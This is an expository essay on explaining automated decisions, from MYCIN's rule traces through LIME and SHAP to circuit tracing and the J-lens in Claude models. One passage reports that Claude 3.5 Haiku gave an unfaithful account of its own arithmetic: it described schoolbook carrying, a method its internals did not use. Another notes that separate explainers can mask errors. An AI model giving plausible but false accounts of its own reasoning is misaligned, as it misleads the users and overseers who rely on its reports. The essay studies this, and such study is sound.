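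MYCIN's rules also left its strategy unstated. One rule about patients taking steroids listed meningitis as its first condition and bacterial infection as its third, so MYCIN checked whether the patient had meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial. Going from the general to the specific is sensible, but the rule's author had expressed this strategy only through the order of the conditions, so MYCIN could not explain the order to a doctor who asked.

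In other cases, the order of MYCIN's questions had no medical purpose. During one consultation, it asked about brain surgery, crowded housing, alcohol, infection in hospital, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns. MYCIN was trying the relevant rules in numerical order, which depended on when somebody had entered them into the system.

Clancey also found that the rules lacked structure, by which he meant the categories that connect pieces of medical knowledge. For example, MYCIN's rules never explicitly recorded that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Teachers routinely use such categories to explain that a new case belongs to a familiar type or that two diseases are easily confused.

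Clancey doubted that the experts had consciously taken the reasoning steps they left out. When he asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or did so slowly and tentatively. The reason for avoiding tetracycline in children is the same for every child, so a doctor doesn't need to go through it each time. The justification may have been missing from the experts' own decision paths as well as from MYCIN's.

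A plausible but false justification can still help someone remember a correct rule. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists had since discredited this explanation, but Clancey thought it was still a useful memory aid.

The reasons missing from a rule matter most in unusual cases. Clancey recalls that meningitis caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus, once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients would normally have caught it in the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried the fungus to the coast. A doctor who understood how the disease spread could make sense of these cases, but a program that only had a rule linking the disease with travel to the valley would have no way to account for them.

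### Recording the strategy

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept its strategy separate from its medical knowledge. To find out how a good diagnostician works, they recorded the classes of Tim Beckett, a Stanford doctor known for his teaching. Clancey noticed that Beckett often gave advice that used no medical terms, such as asking a couple of general questions before focusing on one possibility.

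NEOMYCIN expressed this kind of advice in meta-rules. Davis's meta-rules had referred to particular infections, but NEOMYCIN's contained no medical terms. One was to pursue any unusual causes of a disease. To apply it to bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looked up the unusual causes in its medical knowledge and investigated each one. Hasling and her colleagues counted 74 meta-rules, which they had organised into 30 tasks such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding.

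WHY could now explain the strategy behind a question. When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had recently been in hospital, it explained that it was completing the diagnostic information by looking generally into her medical history. When it asked whether she had a fever, it explained that it was trying to decide whether she had an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Later it used the same task, testing a hypothesis, to ask about a tissue abnormality that would make tuberculosis more likely. The program recorded each use of the task, so its explanation could name the disease it was testing.

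These explanations were faithful because the meta-rules actually chose the questions. Clancey and his colleagues changed how the program worked so that there was a plan to report, rather than falsely presenting MYCIN's numerical order as a careful plan.

The NEOMYCIN team also tried to make the interpreter, the code that applied the meta-rules, explicit by rewriting it as rules in a logic language. Clancey reports that this slowed the program down about tenfold and made the procedure too obscure to read or maintain, so the team returned to the original interpreter.

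Hasling and colleagues add that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. NEOMYCIN also could not justify its meta-rules or explain their order, and it still lacked the medical reasons behind rules such as the one about tetracycline.

### Recording the reasons

William Swartout designed XPLAIN to keep those reasons. According to *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), XPLAIN generated the advice program itself instead of adding justifications to a finished one. A developer first supplied facts about the field, including what causes what, and general principles for solving problems in it. XPLAIN combined these into a working program and recorded which facts and principles had led to each part.

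Swartout applied the method to digitalis, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms if the dose is too high. High blood calcium also makes these rhythms more likely. One of his principles was, roughly, to look for conditions that add to a drug's dangers and to lower the dose if the patient has them. XPLAIN combined this principle with the fact about calcium to derive a step that checks the patient's calcium level and reduces the dose if that level is high. If a doctor asked about this step, XPLAIN could explain the danger to the heart.

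XPLAIN used this reasoning when it wrote the advice program, and the program did not repeat it for each patient. An explanation of the calcium check therefore gives the reason the program contains that step, while a trace shows that the program carried it out. Together they give a doctor a justification that also helped to cause the decision, which MYCIN could not provide.

However, this method does not guarantee that the justification is good. If the developer had been wrong about calcium, XPLAIN would have produced a bad step and accurately explained where it came from. A cardiologist reading that explanation might have spotted the mistake. The method also works only if someone can write down the relevant facts and principles.

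### Explanations built separately

Michael Wick and William Thompson thought that an explanation should not have to follow the path the system took to its conclusion at all. They proposed this in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and developed it in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). In the later article, they complain that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it, because the explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps. Southwick similarly complains that traces included rules that programmers had added only for bookkeeping or efficiency.

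Wick and Thompson instead treated explanation as a separate problem. After the expert system reaches a conclusion, a separate process builds an argument for it, drawing on additional knowledge if necessary. This explanation may follow different reasoning from that which produced the conclusion. Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, notes that some experts even wanted to separate the explainer's knowledge completely from the expert system's.

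One of MYCIN's rules shows why this might help. If a patient's white blood cell count is below 2.5, the rule suggests *E. coli* and two other bacteria. In Clancey's fuller version, a low count weakens the immune system, which leaves the patient vulnerable to organisms that normally live in the body, including *E. coli*. A student would learn much more from that account, but MYCIN's rule goes directly from the count to the bacteria. A separate program that supplied the missing steps would give a sound medical argument that MYCIN had not used.

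Clancey observes that doctors often reach a diagnosis through loose associations and then use a causal story to check that everything fits. For instance, they might conclude that a patient has pneumonia and only then reason that the bacteria in his blood must have come from his lungs. A separate explainer could check MYCIN's diagnoses in a similar way. If it failed to find a good argument for a diagnosis, the doctor would have a reason to re-examine that diagnosis.

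A separate explainer can hide a system's error by justifying its conclusion convincingly. Suppose somebody mistyped one of MYCIN's rules, so that it suggests *E. coli* for any patient over 60. The faulty rule then produces that diagnosis for an elderly man who also has a low white cell count. A separate explainer, given only the diagnosis and the man's records, could argue convincingly that his low white cell count left him vulnerable to the infection. His doctor might be right to accept the diagnosis, but she would not learn about the error, which could harm the next patient over 60. MYCIN's HOW command would have shown her the faulty rule.

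A reconstructive explanation is therefore a post-hoc explanation that may offer an excellent justification and very low faithfulness. That is acceptable if the reader wants to know whether a conclusion is reasonable and understands what kind of account it is. It is dangerous if she takes it for a report of how the system works. Wick and Thompson were right that a full trace can be a poor explanation for a user, but shortening a trace or translating it into ordinary language is safer than replacing it, since the user can still check the shorter version against the original. (Whether explanations actually lead users to better decisions is a separate, experimental question.)

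### How researchers tested MYCIN

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a survey of 200 physicians, which found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The best-known test of MYCIN, however, covered only its prescriptions.

Yu and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, collected ten treatment plans for each of ten patients with meningitis. One plan came from MYCIN and another was the treatment the patient had received. The rest came from five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student. Eight outside specialists, who did not know the source of any plan, then rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

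The evaluators rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism. As in Turing's game, the evaluators did not know the source of each plan, but they were judging the quality of the treatment rather than trying to identify the machine.

Eight evaluators rated each prescriber's plans for ten patients, giving 80 ratings per prescriber. MYCIN therefore had 52 acceptable ratings and the best specialist had 50. That difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the result suggests it performed at about the specialists' level on these cases. The evaluators also rejected about a third of even the highest-rated plans, so they had no agreed set of right answers to judge anyone by.

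Judging MYCIN only by its output was reasonable, because a patient needs the right antibiotic, and judges who had read its rules would have known which plans came from a computer. But the good results encouraged people to expect too much of the rules. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, writes that MYCIN's success in formal evaluations suggested that its knowledge would be suitable for teaching students. The evaluators couldn't have discovered otherwise, because a correct prescription looks the same whether or not the prescriber can explain why a six-year-old shouldn't take tetracycline.

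## How well can the decisions of ordinary statistical models be explained?

MYCIN's developers got their rules from experts, but a bank can fit a model to the records of past borrowers. A loan officer may be able to read the whole model. If it is too complicated for that, engineers can still change its inputs, watch its outputs and try to infer what drove a decision.

### Models that people can read

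In a decision tree, each answer determines the next question, until a branch ends in a decision. A rule list is a set of if-then rules that a program tries in order. An additive score gives points for each fact about a case and adds them up.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS fitted to criminal records from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years:

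1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time without searching for the best combination, so they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida records in under a minute.

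Rudin gives an example of an additive score that predicts arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with no earlier arrests gets one point for being between 18 and 24, for a predicted risk of 50%. A 45-year-old with no earlier arrests loses a point for being over 40, for a predicted risk of 11.9%. Both can see that the whole difference comes from age, and the younger person can argue that age shouldn't count.

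Statisticians also use a more flexible version, the generalised additive model, which replaces the points with curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives its form as

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

Each term depends on one input, or sometimes a pair, so a bank can plot every term and read off how much Marta's income contributed to her score.

Rudin thinks that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 facts about a defendant, yet on the Florida records it was about as accurate as the short rule list. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who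 could read the formula would notice this and could allow for it, but the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin suspects that it would be quite readable if the company published it.

### The price in accuracy and size

Rudin calls the commonly assumed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as income and age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data that her team could then correct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box, a model too complicated or secret to inspect, and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize and, Rudin reports, performed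 no worse than the black boxes.

More recent comparisons only partly support her. *XNNTab* (2025) scores several kinds of model from 0 to 1 on seven datasets. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat both a single tree and logistic regression, a standard additive model, on all seven. The better of these two readable models came within 0.05 of XGBoost on five datasets, but on the hardest dataset XGBoost scored 0.638, the single tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) suggests one reason for such gaps. Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs, though they remain competitive on small datasets.

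Rudin could reply that such tests use fixed datasets, whereas a real team would study its first model and improve the data. This is fair for a bank with good analysts and plenty of time. She concedes that readable models can take more work, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) confirm part of this in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took much longer to train.

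A limited set of records usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. Rudin's other reason for optimism is a conjecture that, if this set is large, it probably includes a simple model. But *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* notes that equally accurate additive models can show quite different patterns. One might give income a steep curve and another a nearly flat one. Whichever model the bank adopts, its curves will accurately show how it scored Marta, but they are weak evidence about why people default.

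A model may also be too big for anyone to read, even if its form is readable. A decision tree with thousands of questions is about as hard to understand as a whole as a neural network, although a loan officer could follow the single branch that applied to Marta.

### When a tree's path includes too much

Even that branch can mislead her. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor (B), and also anyone who has both a steady job (A) and an income of at least 1,000 euros (C). The rule is "approve if B, or if A and C". The bank's program applies it with this tree:

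1. Does the applicant have a steady job? Go to question 2 either way, but remember the answer.
2. Does the applicant have a guarantor? If so, approve. If not, refuse anyone without a steady job and ask the others question 3.
3. Does the applicant earn at least 1,000 euros? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

Marta has a steady job and now brings a guarantor. The path for her application is "steady job, guarantor, approve". That trace is faithful, since the program checked both facts in that order. But the guarantor alone was enough for approval, and Marta might wrongly conclude from the trace that she would have been refused without her job.

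Logicians have a precise term for what she needs. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are, and that contains nothing unnecessary. For an applicant *v* who received decision *c*, a set of inputs *S* is sufficient if

for every possible applicant *x*: if *x* matches *v* on all inputs in *S*, then *x* also receives *c*.

*S* is an abductive explanation if removing any input from it would break this guarantee. Marta's abductive explanation is {guarantor}. Someone with a guarantor, a steady job and a high enough income has two, {guarantor} and {steady job, income}, so a decision can have more than one minimal reason.

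Asking about the guarantor first would shorten Marta's path but lengthen another. An applicant with a steady job and sufficient income but no guarantor would then get the path "no guarantor, steady job, sufficient income", although the last two facts are enough. Every tree for this rule has at least one path with an unnecessary test.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) that a path can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary tests. For example, a rule might refuse anyone with at least one of *m* warning signs. Any tree that applies this rule correctly must check the signs one after another. An applicant who has only the last sign goes through all *m* tests, though that sign alone is enough for refusal. They also prove that a tree avoids redundancy only if every path is a minimal reason. Because a tree's paths never overlap,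 such a tree can only represent a rule that splits into minimal reasons that never apply to the same case. The bank's rule can't be split this way, since some applicants qualify on both grounds.

Izza and colleagues then measured redundancy in trees that two programs had fitted to public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in trees from one program, which its makers sell as a tool for interpretable AI, and 46.9% in trees from the other. One tree, fitted to a lending dataset, had 23 paths, 73% of them redundant. In a tree of 9,969 nodes, one path had 48 steps although nine inputs were enough to determine the decision, partly because the path tested the same input repeatedly. Small trees also had redundant paths, including many textbook examples. An algorithm designed to find the best possible sparse tree produced a tree for the COMPAS data with five paths, three of them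 redundant.

They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. The conclusion depends on that definition, because a redundant path is longer than necessary but contains nothing false. Their algorithms could also remove the redundancy from a whole tree in a fraction of a second. This is fairly good news for Rudin's purposes, since a bank with a tree can give Marta both the exact path and a provably sufficient reason. An engineer looking for a fault in the program needs the path, which shows that it checked her job first, while Marta needs the sufficient reason, which shows that her job made no difference.

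### Explaining a model from the outside

If the bank instead uses a scorer too complicated to read, an engineer can submit altered versions of Marta's file and see how the score changes.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this automatically. It generates many variations on her file, runs the scorer on each and fits a simple additive formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. This formula, called a local surrogate, approximates the scorer for cases like hers, and its coefficients serve as the explanation.

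The result depends on which variations count as close. Suppose the scorer's output drops sharply at an income of 1,000 euros. A surrogate fitted to variations within 50 euros of Marta's 900 will make income look irrelevant, while one fitted to variations within 300 euros will make it look important, though both accurately describe the cases they cover.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. In Rudin's example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. She does not deny that the scores differed by race, which may be objectionable in itself, but the formula did not establish how COMPAS calculated them.

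Shapley values offer a different way to divide up a score. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share the winnings of a team among its players, and a popular method called SHAP applies them to the inputs of a model. Imagine starting from a baseline, such as an average applicant, and switching the inputs to Marta's values one at a time. Each switch changes the score by some amount, but that amount depends on the order. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders. *midr* (2025) describes the method, whose formula for input *j* out of *d* inputs is

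φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have Marta's values. The last bracket is what *j* adds to *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

The values always add up to the difference between Marta's score and the baseline, but they don't fully explain it, as two tiny models show. One approves applicants who have both A *and* B, and the other approves those who have at least one of them. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The applicant in this example has both A and B, and the baseline has neither.

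| Order of switching | "A and B": A adds | "A and B": B adds | "A or B": A adds | "A or B": B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Each input gets a Shapley value of one half under both rules. But under "and" the applicant would lose the loan if she lost either A or B, while under "or" she could lose one of them and keep the loan. Her abductive explanation is therefore {A, B} under "and", and either {A} or {B} under "or". The Shapley values are correct by their own definition, but they don't show which rule the model uses.

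Giving the pair its own share of the credit would distinguish "A and B" from "A or B". "A and B" equals the product AB, so the pair gets all the credit. "A or B" equals A + B − AB, so each input gets positive credit and the pair gets negative credit. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that shares for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that shares for groups of inputs can succeed. But the number of possible groups doubles with every additional input.

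Real inputs also tend to vary together, so the engineer has to decide what "switching off" an input means. Suppose a scorer uses income but not postcode, and people in Marta's district earn little. The interventional version of SHAP fills in her missing income without regard to her postcode, so the postcode gets a share of zero. The conditional version fills it in with incomes typical of her postcode, so the postcode gets a share because it helps to predict her income. A bank could therefore cite the interventional version to show that it ignores postcodes, while a critic could cite the conditional version to accuse it of relying on them. The interventional version seems better for explaining what caused the score, since this scorer does not use the postcode.

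A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the file that would have reversed the decision. Under its original rule on low income and repeated defaults, the bank could tell Marta that she would have got the loan if she had earned 100 euros more, or that she would have got it with one default fewer. Both statements are true, but she can act only on the first. Rudin objects that the "minimal" change differs from person to person, and nothing in the model determines whether 100 euros is a smaller change than one default.

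Counterfactuals do count against another of Rudin's claims, that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful one would simply be the model. This is true of a surrogate that imitates the whole model. A counterfactual makes a much narrower claim, which can be entirely correct and which the bank can check by running the altered file. (Whether it would satisfy a legal duty to explain is another matter.)

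### What the shares don't predict

People often use feature attributions to answer what-if questions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured outcome. They prove that inferences like this can be no better than guessing.

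The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's share depends only on that input's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks.

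Suppose a model scores applicants using only their income, the average score is 0.5, and Marta's is 0.8. Completeness then requires income's share to be 0.3. This share compares her with the average applicant, so it does not show whether her score would rise or fall if she earned slightly more. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem occurs with many inputs. For any behaviour near her file and any share, some model has both, because changing a model's behaviour far from her file can change the share without affecting its behaviour nearby.

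The theorem concerns a person who uses the share to decide between two possibilities, say that more income would raise the score or that it would lower it. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which she is certain to be right in each case, whichever model she faces. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so it does equally well. The result applies to any class of models that includes functions made of a few straight pieces, such as ordinary neural networks. It does not apply to classes of only linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

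Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that SHAP can also fail outside this worst case, on models that, like the bank's scorer, nobody designed to fool it. They prove that for a very simple family of one-input formulas, *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn at random, the sign of the share is wrong at least a quarter of the time under certain conditions. They also trained neural networks on five tables of data, including credit applications, and three sets of images. They then tested how well explanation methods could show whether raising an input would raise a network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, sometimes did much better on the tables. On the images, no method clearly beat guessing.

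These experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although they covered only neural networks and two kinds of question. SHAP compares an applicant with a baseline and may do that well, but it is a mistake to read the result as advice about what to change.

### When the methods disagree

Different methods of explaining the same decision may give different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often disagreed. In interviews for the study, 84% of practitioners said they had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and the researchers found that people had no principled way of resolving them. When methods disagree, a bank could choose the explanation it prefers.

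*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Engineers would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model works. Agreement may still be a good sign if the training has made the model closer to linear around each case, because the methods tend to be right under that condition.

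A single method can also give different explanations of the same decision. LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, both rely on random samples, so running either one twice on the same file gives slightly different shares. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared this random variation with the change caused by recoding an input such as age. KernelSHAP's share for age moved by more than its random variation in all six conditions tested, while LIME's did so in only two. Recoding materially changed the SHAP explanation in most cases, but it changed only 0.8% to 5.8% of the predictions. The reasons an applicant is given for a refusal can therefore depend on how her age was formatted, although the new shares are not necessarily errors, because recoding can alter how a model works.

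### Where these methods still help

SHAP remains useful for models that combine many decision trees, such as XGBoost. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls tabular data SHAP's strongest fit, because the TreeSHAP algorithm can calculate the values for such models exactly and quickly, without random sampling. It recommends using the interventional version by default and discussing the conditional version where inputs are structurally related. Exact values don't vary between runs, but TreeSHAP still has the limit shown by the "A and B" and "A or B" example, where the shares were also exact.

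Attributions can also be useful when analysed across many decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses them as input to a second program that looks for signs of unfair treatment, and finds SHAP more stable than LIME for this purpose. This use does not require treating one applicant's attributions as the reason for her refusal, which is close to Rudin's suggestion to call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) supports her broader view, repeating that models readable by design are often preferable for high-stakes decisions because attributions may be unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning.

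The methods also reveal different things about a model. *Cutpurse* (2026), which studies how attackers copy models by querying them, notes that SHAP gives the size of an input's influence but not the value at which the decision changes. LIME's usual version sorts numbers into ranges and reports the edges of the range an applicant falls into. LIME sets those edges itself, so Marta shouldn't mistake them for the bank's cut-off.

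For a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler method, running the model many times and looking at the results. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs of a reasonably smooth model. This check would never raise a false alarm, and it would detect more than 90% of the cases in which changing an input by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. Answering Marta's question about her postcode takes far fewer runs. The bank can resubmit her file once for each of the city's other postcodes, changing nothing else. If any of those files gets a loan, her postcode made a difference.

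## How much of a decision can be read inside a neural network?

Resubmitting Marta's file with other postcodes would show whether her postcode affected the decision, but not how the model used it. The model might have treated the postcode as a sign of her ethnicity or of local unemployment, or reproduced a pattern in old refusals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to distinguish these possibilities by examining a network's weights and activations to work out which steps it performed.

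*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, points out that a network's activations have no labels and that a single unit may take part in several unrelated computations. Researchers therefore have to find patterns that a person can recognise before they can trace how one pattern leads to another.

### Drawing a graph of the computation

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for drawing a model's steps as a graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models.

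For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's numbers separately. The MLPs are the harder part to read, so Ameisen and colleagues replace them:

1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from the same inputs. The training penalises it for using many units at once, so only a few of its units are active on any token. These units are the features.
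2. They label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. A feature that responds to Houston, the Alamo and Dallas might get the label "Texas".
3. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model, which by itself chooses the same next token as the original in only about half of cases.
4. For the prompt they want to study, they add error terms, which are the differences between the MLPs' real outputs and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention part at the values it had in the original run. The replacement model now gives exactly the original output.
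5. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to every later one.

This last step is simple because, once attention is fixed, the contributions add up. Apart from a constant, the input to a feature *t* is

Σ *a*ₛ × *w*ₛ→ₜ,

where *a*ₛ is the activation of an earlier feature *s* and *w*ₛ→ₜ is the strength of its connection to *t*. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the answer. The researchers then delete the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

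The error terms also appear in the graph. They have arrows leading out but none leading in, because the method can't trace where they came from.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, which might reach the same output differently. Researchers test it by intervention, turning a feature up or down in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The free software package *circuit-tracer* lets other people draw these graphs and run the same kind of test.

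### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly completed the sentence with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have relied on an association between Dallas and Austin, since many texts mention them together.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The words "capital" and "state" activated features that make the model name a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route, so the model seems to have used two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

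To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced the capital of California. The word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so nobody could have confirmed the step from the text alone.

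### Two ways to add 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, two groups of features work in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The answer depends on both. If the sum is between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method that children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. This explanation is plausible, and it is also a good justification, because anyone who follows it will get 95. But it is unfaithful, since the graph contains no such carrying step. The model has probably read many explanations of addition by people, while its own method developed in training without anyone describing it. (Whether systems or people can ever report their own reasons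 reliably is a larger question.)

The Dallas and addition examples are among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only part of the mechanism. This figure measures how often the researchers felt they had learned something, not how often a graph was correct. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, says that a person also needed several hours to interpret a prompt of a few dozen words. A loan file could be much longer.

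The method works outside Claude, at least on small models. Anthropic used it to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, whose weights Google and Meta have published. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. Anthropic was one of the five, so this work was not a fully independent check.

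### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that needs less computation and doesn't require training a second network. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns the residual stream at any layer into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, either immediately or later.

Suppose an engineer slightly changes one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. The numbers in the final layer will change too, both for the current token and for later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all these effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendencies with the peculiarities of that prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand prompts:

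*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

Here *h*_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ for token *t*, and *h*_final,t′ is the residual stream in the final layer for the same token or a later one, *t*′. The average covers the prompts and all such pairs of tokens. To read a layer, the researchers calculate

lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ)).

Multiplying by *J*_ℓ estimates what the layer's numbers would typically contribute to the final layer. The "norm" step rescales the result, the model's own table *W*_U gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*_ℓ and treats every layer as if it were the last, so it often produces gibberish for earlier layers.

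The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, called a J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all patterns formed by adding together a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. At any moment, the J-space part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The clearest example is a calculation with two intermediate results. When asked to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. The number 21 reached the top of the J-lens list in one layer, 42 reached it some layers later, and 49 reached it only near the end of the network. The example also shows how the lens differs from an attribution graph, because the lens reveals that the model calculated 21 before 42 but not how it added 4 to 17.

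### Swapping spiders for ants

A word in the J-lens list might be a by-product that has no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by exchanging one word's vector for another's. They measure how strongly each vector is present, swap the two strengths and leave everything else in the residual stream alone:

*h*_new = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

*V* contains the two vectors, *c* contains their strengths, and σ swaps those strengths. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" has a strength of 0.5, the formula removes 2.5 units of the spider vector and adds 2.5 units of the ant vector.

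The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

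The spider vector might contain a trace of "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swaps like the spider one took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than the answer swaps, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activations. They found each middle concept by another method, averaging the activations from several prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split this pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions:

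| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The word's J-lens vector | 60% |
| The part of the pattern inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space contained only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation but had most of the effect. The part outside also had some effect, mostly because later layers used it to restore the concept to the J-space.

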